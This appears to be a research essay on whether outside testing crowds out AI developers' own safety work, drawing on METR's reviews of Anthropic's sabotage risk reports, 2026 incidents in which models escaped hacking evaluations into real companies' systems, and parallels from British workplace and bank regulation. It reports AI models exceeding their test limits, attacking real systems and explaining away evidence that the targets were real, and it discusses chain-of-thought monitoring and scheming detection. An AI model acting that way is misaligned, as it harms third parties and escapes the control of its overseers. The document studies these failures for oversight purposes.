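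The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic replied that its training had involved negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

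This is a small example of crowding in. Anthropic's staff investigated because an outsider had asked, and their findings cast doubt on the company's first answer. Over the whole review, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, although some of the final 12 were new.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team was reviewing the same report at the time. The two later reports also had internal reviews, so METR's arrival did not cause the simplest form of crowding out, in which internal reviews end.

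The second review covered the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February, and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so anyone can compare them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the changes resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. Most of these were about Anthropic's argument. For instance, METR had objected that the argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when such goals might also come from earlier training. Anthropic could resolve an objection like that by rewriting the report in the six days it had.

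Objections that called for new experiments lasted longer. In October 2025 METR suggested testing whether models could tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and asked for better ways to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Its main complaints in March 2026 centred on weaknesses in those two areas. Anthropic had also left out a condition from its 2025 report, that no other major developer was using Claude on a large scale, and METR was still asking for it after the revision. The second report came less than four months after the first review, so Anthropic may have been slow rather than neglectful. Still, this suggests that an outside review improves the document faster than it improves the research behind it.

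The third was METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic had based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

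Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never said so. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this. In March, METR had itself written that all five had changed their answers, and it found the error only when it returned to the survey for its next review.

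METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic may not have been counting on outside evidence to fill the gap in its case, but the episode shows how a developer could come to treat outside review as sufficient. A busy manager who read only that METR agreed would miss that METR had found the company's evidence inadequate.

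Anthropic now cites METR in a similar way. It wrote in its June 2026 system card that the new model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". Anthropic still presents the judgment as its own and uses the outside test to support it. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have held the model back if its own tests had looked worse than METR's.

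All three reviews covered models already in public use, so Anthropic could not have relied on them when deciding to release those models. Anthropic also chose to invite METR and could have vetoed publication of either of the 2026 reviews, so the reviews show what a willing company does but reveal little about other companies. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and in 2025 it managed to interview only one employee to check them.

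METR has since tried assessing a company as a whole. In a June progress report, METR (2026) calls this much more promising for risks from misaligned models than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Repeating the assessments would also let testers check whether the company had acted on the last recommendations.

### What America's retreat could reveal

CAISSI's retreat could also help test whether government testing crowds out developers' own safety work or encourages it. Developers can be expected to do more as CAISSI weakens if its testing was crowding out their work, and less if it was encouraging it. Researchers would need to be careful about what changed and when, because CAISSI stopped publishing in June, while it was still testing models in private and before the new framework in August.

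In the previous section's model, q was the chance that an outsider catches a flaw the firm has missed, and F was the firm's loss if it was caught. If CAISI tests as before but keeps the results private, q stays the same and F falls, because a bad result no longer makes the news. In the model, developers would then search less for flaws.

Hacking may be an exception. Analysts told Hindustan Times that national-security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release, which would be expensive for a developer. So F may have risen for hacking while it fell for biology, and researchers could compare the two within one company. If fear of an outside finding drives internal work, effort on hacking should have held up better since the summer than effort on biology.

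Developers had another reason to spend more on preventing hacking after their own agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. Some paused work on their strongest models as a result. In September, leading companies also joined a voluntary pact that Trump described as "tremendous self-policing", and evaluators began to move into developers' offices. Any of these could have raised internal effort while CAISI was declining. AISI was still testing, so a developer whose models went to both institutes may have noticed little difference.

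To sort this out, researchers would need monthly figures from each developer, starting well before June 2026, for the staff hours and computing time it spent on each kind of danger. They would also need to know which models CAISSI had examined, for how long, and what it had told the developer. The most useful cases would be dangers or companies that only CAISSI had covered. Records of release decisions would help researchers see whether managers had begun to ask their own staff questions they used to leave to the government. The developers hold most of this information and CAISSI holds the rest. By August, Congress was asking why CAISSI's reports had stopped.

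OpenAI, at least, responded to the retreat by arguing that CAISI should keep its powers and, according to AP, get more money. Any of three motives could explain this lobbying. OpenAI may find the tests useful for its own safety work, it may prefer a friendly civilian tester to a security agency that can delay a release, or it may want a government test to spare it some work.

Developers' own testing could also influence how much testing the government does. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing plays if officials encourage the largest companies to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. On his account, strong internal testing could give the government a reason to do less. If developers' effort rose first and CAISI weakened in response, the pattern would look like proof that government testing crowds out developers' own work. The figures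 would have to be dated closely enough to show which change came first.

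## AI test incidents of 2026 and who answered for them

The break-ins that led some developers to pause work in 2026 happened while the developers were testing how well their models could hack. In several cases the developer had hired another company to build the test, so either company could have checked that the test was safe to run.

### Irregular's tests at four developers

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks for AI models to attack. Developers use these networks before releasing a model to find out how dangerous its hacking abilities could be. They remove some of the model's usual safeguards for the test, so the simulated network has to prevent the model from reaching real ones.

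On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own old tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

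Irregular had built the environments and invented the target companies, one of which shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither company knew until Anthropic's review, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that the first search had skipped. At least some of Irregular's tests had therefore been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic wrote in September that the seven runs had each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so somebody watching live would probably have had time to step in. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search to about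 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This looks like crowding in, since preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find its own mistake.

OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar cases in the first week of August, and Google followed in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told the developers about their cases in late July. Anthropic, at least, had already found its own cases and says it notified Irregular.

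OpenAI attributed its case to a "testing-environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Meta also pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the company had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full review once it had established the facts, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

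The table includes two cases that didn't involve Irregular.

| Break-in | Who set up the test | Who found or reported it | How the developer explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, four incidents | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic supplied the prompt | Anthropic, in July and August | A misunderstanding between the companies; later, also faults in its models |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models | Irregular | Irregular told the developers in late July | OpenAI and Meta pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular |
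| Claude Mythos 5, reported 4 August | AISI, which gave the model internet access on purpose | AISI | Failures of security and of the model |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's security team | Problems of its own |

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the clash of names and said that internet access had been unintentional. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

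Irregular also explained why the break-ins were hard to spot. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and Antena 3 reports that it has only about 35 employees. Fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking tests fill the logs with attacks, so ordinary security alarms go off all the time. Some tests also need a controlled internet connection to be realistic, because real attackers have internet access. These are good reasons for missing an attack in the logs, but they don't explain why nobody checked the connection before the runs began.

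Irregular described all the disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents each arose in a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). On 7 August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected any other customers. It later explained that its report had waited for some of the parties to finish their own disclosures. An outside tester that puts its customers' disclosure plans first cannot be relied on to warn the public, so that duty stays with the developer, though Google took about seven weeks to meet it.

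Anthropic listed several checks that would have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular said whose job it was to confirm that the test was isolated. This fits Schuett's description of two teams that each assume the other is handling a risk. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that the contract gave the job to Irregular and somebody there forgot. The companies could settle the question by publishing what they had agreed.

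### Ownership lost and taken back at Anthropic

Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security in early April, long before it knew about any of the break-ins. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this work alongside Anthropic's response to the incidents, but the reassignment was not part of that response.

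Anthropic was spending heavily on security, but it later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live but had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. This gap is the best evidence that contracting out tests had weakened Anthropic's responsibility for the risk, although the size of its security staff would have suggested the opposite.

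But Anthropic had also neglected its own tests. When it checked them in August, it found faults in their isolation that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. This may have been partly because staff thought all such tests were fairly safe. Anthropic said in July that a test that uses only fictional scenarios can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Staff built an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. The company then asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to new practices. Partners should run tests without internet access by default, confirm this before each evaluation, tell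 the model exactly what it may attack and monitor it live.

Under these rules, Anthropic sets the standard but leaves most of the checking to the people who run the test. That's sensible provided that Anthropic verifies their work. In July it promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, but in its August post it gave partners detailed instructions without explaining how it would confirm that they followed them. If it trusts their commitments without verifying them, it will again be relying on someone else's assurance that the test is isolated.

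Anthropic's statements about blame are hard to reconcile. In July it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which takes on the work without quite admitting fault. In August it wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because they took place in another company's environment. But in the same post it conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment, and relying on a single layer that another company controls is a security decision.

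Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, after closer study, Anthropic found more fault with the models themselves, concluding that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

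Irregular built the environment, but only Anthropic could have trained the model differently. Anthropic could already blame Irregular, its contractor, yet it kept investigating and found more fault with its own model. This is fairly strong evidence that it had taken back responsibility. Anthropic had also agreed to an eight-week METR investigation, with access to transcripts and staff, so it had reason to expect that METR would find whatever it left out. But its first search began before any of this, two days after a rival's disclosure.

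Responsibility at Anthropic was therefore diluted, but the company largely took it back after the failure. Much less is public about the other three developers' internal changes, so Anthropic's responsibility may seem more diluted, and more fully recovered, than theirs simply because Anthropic published more. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would keep working with Irregular. METR wrote in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

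### Hugging Face and OpenAI's own test

The July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself, so outsourced testing cannot explain it. METR later spent six unpaid days investigating at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. ComplexDiscovery reported that Hugging Face's security team had detected the activity and begun to contain it before OpenAI disclosed anything.

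Keeping tests in-house does not guarantee safety. OpenAI had full control over this test and no outside partner that might have been expected to check it, but it still failed to contain its models, on a larger scale than in any known Irregular case.

However, OpenAI's models broke through a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas in Irregular's tests the barrier was missing. Two careful companies could easily have missed the unknown flaw, but either company involved in Irregular's tests could have found the missing barrier by looking, and each could have left that check to the other. The Hugging Face attack shows that containment can fail without a contractor, but contracting out may still have contributed to the failures at Irregular.

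This time OpenAI had nobody else to name as responsible. Techzine's *AI model development needs a security fix, but how?* interpreted the company's statements and actions as acknowledging that people were at fault, and noted with surprise that there appeared to be no lawsuit over the attack. California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

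Liability is less clear when a contractor has set up the test. In August neither Irregular nor the three developers then known to be involved answered Martin's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch. The victims had no say in how the companies divided the work. A developer also has less reason to check the test if it can leave the victims or its contractor to bear the losses.

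### Why testing the finished model is not enough

On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the problem had arisen much earlier in development. It concluded that meaningful external testing needs embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

A test at the end of development cannot prevent harm that a model has already done. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case, recommending earlier tests and better forecasts of what a model will be able to do over more testing just before release. In July 2026 OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its deployment evaluations had not captured, by an unreleased model in limited internal use. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened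 the safeguards before letting staff use the model again under monitoring.

Passing a test just before release is evidence about the version going to customers. A manager who treats it as sufficient ignores the months in which the developer trained the model, tested it and used it internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the customer version has. Testing can itself be dangerous, so managers need to decide whether a test is safe to run before they have any results. They can't leave that decision to an outside tester who approves the model later.

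Anthropic's incidents point to a different weakness in testing before release. Its own audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. When researchers later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that these simulations may not predict real-world behaviour, but the results suggest that a test of the finished model could have given a warning if it had included such an exercise. Testing earlier would not have helped if the testers had still left it out.

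Apollo's conclusion about embedded evaluators also depends on the premise that developers won't find these problems well enough by themselves. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic found its own break-ins, though it missed one until it was preparing for METR. Hugging Face noticed the attack against it without any access to OpenAI.

Apollo Research has suggested that developers may fall short at detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, because this work does little to make a product sell. Outside evaluators, it says, could pool the expertise and use it at several companies, though it accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders could. This arrangement might work well, but it could give developers less reason to build that expertise themselves, and their managers might then struggle to judge what the outsiders told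 them.

Apollo stands to benefit from the wider access it recommends. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that by November Apollo was one of four evaluators with agreements to work with OpenAI, and that it planned to place a team of six there for four months. Readers don't have to trust Apollo on timing, because they can compare the date of an attack with the date of a release. Its claim that only employee-level access is enough is harder to check.

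## British workplace safety and the Robens report of 1972

The Robens committee spent two years studying accidents at work for the British government. In its 1972 report, it complained that outside regulation had weakened people's own efforts on safety. The committee's chairman, Lord Robens, had run the National Coal Board, the state mining company, for most of the 1960s. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, traces the inquiry to officials' modest wish to tidy up the law. Worries about the economy and industrial relations then turned it into a review of the state's whole role in workplace safety.

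### Too much law

According to the committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), nine groups of statutes dealt with safety at work, supported by nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations. In England five government departments and seven inspectorates enforced them, with help from local authorities. A chemical works might answer to several inspectorates, while about five million people, including those in hospitals and schools, worked under no safety statute.

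The rules also became outdated. One set, from 1921, governed a lead-making process that nobody used any more. New regulations for factories, offices and shops took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen, according to History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*.

At Dudgeons Wharf, where a contractor was demolishing old oil tanks, the factory inspector didn't know whether the rules for factories or for construction sites applied, so he asked his superior. Nobody had decided two weeks later, when there was an explosion. The committee did not blame the legal doubt for it, but thought the inspector should have been free to ask who knew most about oil tanks.

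The committee believed that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy", and that the law was making it worse. It argued that having so many rules had taught people to think of safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies", and that they relied too much on the state and too little on their own efforts. It placed the main responsibility on those who created the risks and those who worked with them.

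The committee suspected that other safeguards could have the same effect. It was wary of making every large firm appoint a safety officer, because the officer's colleagues sometimes behaved as if the appointment had reduced their own responsibilities. If that's right, an AI developer's internal safety team could weaken the sense of responsibility among the developer's managers, just as an outside tester could.

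### The evidence that inspection caused apathy

The committee heard from 183 organisations and individuals, and its members went with inspectors to factories, mines and farms. But its only evidence that the law itself bred apathy was some submissions making that claim and its own impressions from talking to people. Its one example was that some witnesses wanted inspectors to visit more often. They may have wanted this because they had come to depend on inspectors or because they hardly ever saw one.

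The committee's report also explains apathy in another way. Serious accidents are rare in any one person's working life, so few people learn from experience to fear them. This would be true whatever the law. The committee never tried to separate this cause from the other, and it admitted that too little was known about human and organisational causes of accidents.

The Robens committee could have made some rough comparisons to check whether regulation discouraged voluntary effort. If it did, the five million people not covered by the safety statutes should have been taking unusually good care of themselves. The committee reported no sign of this, and it recommended bringing nearly all of them under the law. Inspectors visited some mines every week, yet the committee found close co-operation on safety there, and miners' own representatives carried out more than 5,500 inspections of coal mines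 in 1970. This doesn't show that inspection helped, because mining is dangerous enough to keep people alert whatever inspectors do, but it is some evidence against the view that inspection breeds apathy.

International figures also give some reason to doubt the committee's argument. The committee thought that official supervision in Britain was probably unsurpassed, and Britain had the lowest death rate in manufacturing of the eight countries it listed. The rate was 0.04 per thousand workers a year, compared with 0.09 in Czechoslovakia, the next lowest. However, the committee warned that countries counted deaths differently, and a system that had worked well might still have reached its limit.

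Inspectors rarely visited ordinary factories. About 450 general inspectors covered some 400,000 premises, or nearly 900 each, and aimed to give every factory a general inspection once every four years. They returned to follow up problems or investigate accidents, but the committee found routine visits "brief, superficial and usually unproductive". Managers therefore had little reason to rely on inspectors to catch what they missed. The claim that regulation weakened managers' own responsibility makes more sense if managers treated the rulebook as a complete list of dangers and didn't look for others.

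In the report's best example, a factory inspector told the owner of a laundry that a spin-dryer was defective. The owner dealt with the complaint by moving the machine, without fixing it, to his self-service launderette, which the law did not cover because it had no employees. There it seriously injured two children.

A much worse case involved Robens's own organisation, the Coal Board. In 1966 one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Mines inspectors had only limited responsibility for tips, and the Coal Board had no proper policy for them. The launderette's owner and the Coal Board both neglected a danger that inspectors did not cover, but we can't tell whether they would have been more careful without inspectors. The committee used the launderette story to argue that the law should cover more.

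### Production pressure and weak enforcement

Few people in 1972 doubted that apathy about safety was common in workplaces, but there was a dispute about its cause. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1973), one speaker said that anyone who had spent a fortnight in a steelworks or car plant could have told the Robens committee about the apathy in ten minutes.

Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong, two sociologists, attacked the apathy argument in *Safety or Profit* (1973). They studied accidents in a factory where men had been hurt while trying to keep production going after something in the process had failed. The men had broken safety rules under steady pressure from foremen and managers to keep up output. Nichols and Armstrong argued that the men took risks because the firm rewarded production, and that a better attitude to safety would not have changed that. A. D. Woolf, writing in the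 *Industrial Law Journal* the same year, thought Robens had taken the wrong approach and the trouble was weak enforcement. Another critic, Patrick Kinnersly, called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everybody pulled together (quoted in HSM's *Lesson in safety*, 2022).

The committee's figures support the complaint about enforcement. Factory inspectors said they found several breaches of the law on almost every visit. In 1970 they made about 300,000 visits but prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. The average fine was £40, so fines totalled less than 40p per visit. Inspectors visited one London asbestos firm many times between 1953 and 1968 and knew that conditions were bad. They prosecuted the firm successfully in 1964 but apparently never asked a court to order improvements. Former employees later won large damages for asbestosis, a lung disease.

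A firm in that position might well neglect safety because being caught cost so little, not because it trusted the inspector to keep its workers safe. In the algebraic model of a firm's choice, this is a low F, and the remedy is to raise F.

The committee had answers to some of this. It thought there were too many workplaces to enforce the rules strictly everywhere, and that prosecution punished past events without curing their causes. It also had evidence from 140 building sites that inspectors had watched for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents there involved a clear breach of regulations, so enforcing the existing rules more strictly would have done little about the other 220. That is a good argument against relying on more of the same rules, but it doesn't answer Nichols and Armstrong, because the rules were mostly about guards, lighting and ventilation, and a foreman could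 obey all of them while demanding dangerous speed. The committee did complain of managers who thought only about production, but it treated this as a failure of attitude and organisation.

One of the Robens report's answers does not apply to AI. Inspectors could never have watched 400,000 premises closely, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

### The 1974 Act

Parliament adopted much of the committee's plan in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act gave every employer a general duty to protect its employees' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a similar duty to protect members of the public whom its work might endanger. An employer could no longer defend itself by showing that no regulation mentioned the danger. If prosecuted, it had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

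Employers also had to write down their safety policy and show it to their staff. The committee had hoped that writing the policy would make careless employers think. It had been more cautious about worker involvement, recommending a general duty to consult because it thought compulsory representatives were too rigid. The Act and later regulations went further and let recognised trade unions appoint safety representatives with their own rights, as *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?* describes. These representatives could check the workplace every day, which inspectors could not.

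The Act kept firms under outside inspection and gave inspectors stronger powers. A single body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), replaced most of the separate inspectorates, and its inspectors could issue two new kinds of notice that the committee had asked for. An improvement notice ordered an employer to fix a fault by a certain date, and the inspector did not have to go to court first. A prohibition notice stopped a dangerous activity, at once if necessary. Employers could appeal, but ignoring a notice was a crime. The committee had said plainly that it was not arguing for a milder approach. It wanted inspectors to spend less time on routine visits and more on serious problems, and it wanted higher fines for the worst offenders.

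The committee wanted even more outside control for the most dangerous sites. It worried that licensing could encourage people to think that the licensing authority, not the owner, was responsible for a risk, but it still recommended licences for bulk stores of dangerous chemicals and for especially hazardous work such as demolition. Where one failure could be a disaster, it accepted some loss of owners' responsibility in exchange for tighter control. This weakens the case for quoting Robens against outside testing of AI, because a frontier developer has more in common with a chemical store than with a shop. Later writers on regulation developed the combination of a firm's own safety plan and an outside enforcer into a general theory.

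### Deaths at work before and after the Act

HSE counted 651 employees killed at work in 1974 and 124 workers, including the self-employed, in 2024/25, a fall of about four-fifths. The HSM column by the head of NEBOSH, which sets workplace safety exams, credits the Act with a larger fall, from over 1,000 deaths a year to about a tenth of that. The column's starting figure seems to include seamen and people killed in road transport, whom HSE's modern count mostly leaves out.

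But deaths were already falling before the Act, as the committee's figures show.

| Employees killed at work in Great Britain | 1961 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 368 | 325 |
| Construction | 264 | 203 |
| Mines and quarries | 284 | 124 |
| Railways | 167 | 68 |
| Seamen | 154 | 71 |
| All others counted | 226 | 194 |
| Total | 1,463 | 985 |

The committee saw no clear trend in these numbers and feared that safety had reached a plateau. That was roughly true of factories, but total deaths fell by a third. Mines and quarries and the railways accounted for more than half of the fall, and both industries were shrinking.

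Employment kept moving out of dangerous work after 1974. About 345,000 people worked in mines and quarries when the committee reported, and the 124 deaths there in 1970 amount to about 36 per 100,000 workers. The factory rate over the 1960s was 4.5. If all the mine and quarry workers had moved to factory jobs, there would have been about 108 fewer deaths a year, even if no mine or factory had become safer. Britain closed its last deep coal mine in 2015. Factory jobs also gave way to jobs in offices and shops, where the death rate in 1970 was about 0.4 per 100,000.

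These moves can't explain all of the improvement, because factories became safer too. HSE's recent death rates for manufacturing are below 1 per 100,000 workers. Yet the factory rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between the first decade of the twentieth century and the 1960s, under the laws that the committee wanted to replace. The committee attributed that earlier fall to better technology, better medical care and rising expectations, all of which continued after 1974. The Act may have sped up the improvement, but national totals can't show by how much.

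Even a reliable estimate of the Act's effect would not settle the argument about apathy, because the Act made two changes at once. It introduced a general duty on employers and a plan to replace detailed rules, as Robens wanted, and it provided an enforcer with stronger powers, as his critics wanted. Finding out how inspection affects a firm's own effort requires varying the inspections while keeping the rest of the law the same. California did roughly this much later, when it randomly chose which workplaces to inspect.

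## Banks before 2008: compliance, credit ratings and risk judgment

British bank supervisors had much closer contact with firms than factory inspectors did. By 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks, was meeting the central risk team at HBOS about once a month, but HBOS still failed in October 2008.

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which mostly did ordinary lending. *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) puts HBOS's losses on company loans at about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. HBOS lost another £14.5 billion in Ireland and Australia, and £7.2 billion in the division that managed its funding and investments. Together these losses would have made HBOS insolvent even if it had never run short of cash.

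HBOS used the three lines model. Each division had its own risk staff, a central team called Group Risk oversaw them, and internal audit checked the work of both. *The failure of HBOS plc* (FCA and PRA, 2015), a report by the two regulators that replaced the FSA, concludes that this design broadly suited the bank but that HBOS carried it out badly.

### A clean review and a cheaper appointment

In January 2004 the FSA worried that HBOS was growing faster than its controls. A senior supervisor told James Crosby, the chief executive, that the bank was an outlier and its controls were behind the industry's. The FSA raised HBOS's required capital ratio from 9.0% to 9.5% and ordered an independent review of the bank's risk management. The accounting firm PwC carried out the review.

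PwC interviewed 63 people, read policies and minutes, and sat in on committees. Its report does not mention testing whether staff had correctly identified and measured any particular risk, and the FSA had not asked for such tests. PwC concluded that the system was generally working well, but added that a bank run this way would be safe only if the central teams challenged the divisions and had "teeth". In December 2004 the FSA dropped the extra capital requirement and told HBOS that it would rely considerably on Group Risk and internal audit.

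By then HBOS was reorganising Group Risk under a new director, and it had hired a head-hunter to look for outside candidates. But the FCA and PRA found that once it was clear the FSA had accepted PwC's findings, senior managers decided to appoint an insider because of the "significant difference in cost". They chose Jo Dawson, who came from sales and had never worked in risk. Three people held the post in the next three years. None was a risk specialist, and none stayed longer than 18 months.

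This is unusually direct evidence of crowding out because it shows the bank's own reasoning. Managers took the favourable outside review as a reason to spend less on the team that was supposed to provide the "teeth". They might not have hired a specialist even without the review, since Crosby also saw the job as a step towards a more senior one for Dawson.

### Paul Moore and the KPMG review

Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, was HBOS's head of regulatory risk in 2004. His team checked whether managers were following the FSA's rules. By his account, HBOS told him on 8 November that he was redundant. Two days later Crosby told the FSA that Moore had agreed to leave. In December Moore went to the FSA with his solicitor and alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and raising concerns. He also said that Dawson was unfit for her new post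 and that the Retail division was culturally unwilling to accept challenge.

Moore's warnings became famous in February 2009, when he told MPs that a strategy to "grow assets at all costs" had ruined the bank, as The Independent reported. He said he had lost his job after warning that HBOS was "going too fast", according to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*. Crosby, by then the FSA's deputy chairman, resigned. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he had used his seat on the FSA's board to influence its supervision of HBOS.

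The complaint that the FSA recorded in 2004 was narrower. Moore told supervisors that he had good relations with every division except Retail, but the losses that sank the bank came from other divisions. His case was therefore better evidence that risk staff had trouble challenging managers than that particular loans would go bad.

HBOS commissioned an outside review of Moore's allegations, in consultation with the FSA. The bank first suggested PwC, but the FSA thought PwC had a potential conflict of interest because it had just reviewed the same risk function. KPMG also had a potential conflict, since it audited HBOS's accounts and Moore had been a partner there. The FSA preferred the quality of KPMG's past work and said it would probably not object if a separate part of the firm did the review and Moore formally consented. HBOS never obtained his formal consent, although Moore later said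 he had not objected at the outset. One of the two KPMG partners on the review had worked in the same team as Moore.

KPMG's investigators spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. They reported in April 2005 that they had seen no evidence that HBOS had made Moore redundant for doing his job too well. They thought his poor relationships with important colleagues were a key factor, and they found nothing to show that Dawson was unfit. They criticised the bank for leaving the duties of Moore's team unclear, though they thought it had mainly been up to him to clarify them.

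KPMG's defenders can cite Crosby's formal complaint that the investigators had interviewed "far too many people for far too long" and had been needlessly hostile as evidence that the review was not a whitewash. The FCA and PRA thought the review appeared comprehensive but considered it inappropriate, even by the standards of the time, to have appointed the bank's own auditor.

The Herald reported that Crosby later told the parliamentary commission that the review was "completely independent" and that HBOS had not removed Moore for challenging the bank. According to the journalist Fraser, Moore replied that HBOS could not have made his post redundant because the regulator required banks to have someone in it. Moore also asked the Sunday Herald why the bank's auditors had been looking into his allegations at all.

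The review relied heavily on HBOS's non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the bank. KPMG told the FSA that these directors had been so outspoken against Moore that the case against him was largely incontestable. They were well placed to say whether he was difficult to work with, but most had no background in banking and depended on what executives told them, so they were poorly placed to judge whether he was right.

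The FSA approved Dawson in March 2005, when KPMG had presented only its preliminary findings, and in May it considered Moore's case closed. KPMG had reasoned that a risk director didn't need technical expertise if the people under her had it. HBOS had planned for Dawson to have two direct reports, Moore and Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk. Moore had already left, and Smith left later in 2005. Dawson said that her team was still strong and that she had recruited a former consultancy partner for specialist support, but nobody repeated KPMG's review.

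| Date | Outside checks | HBOS's risk staff |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | FSA raises the capital requirement and calls for a stronger Group Risk | Moore becomes head of regulatory risk |
| November 2004 | PwC's favourable review is complete | HBOS tells Moore he is redundant |
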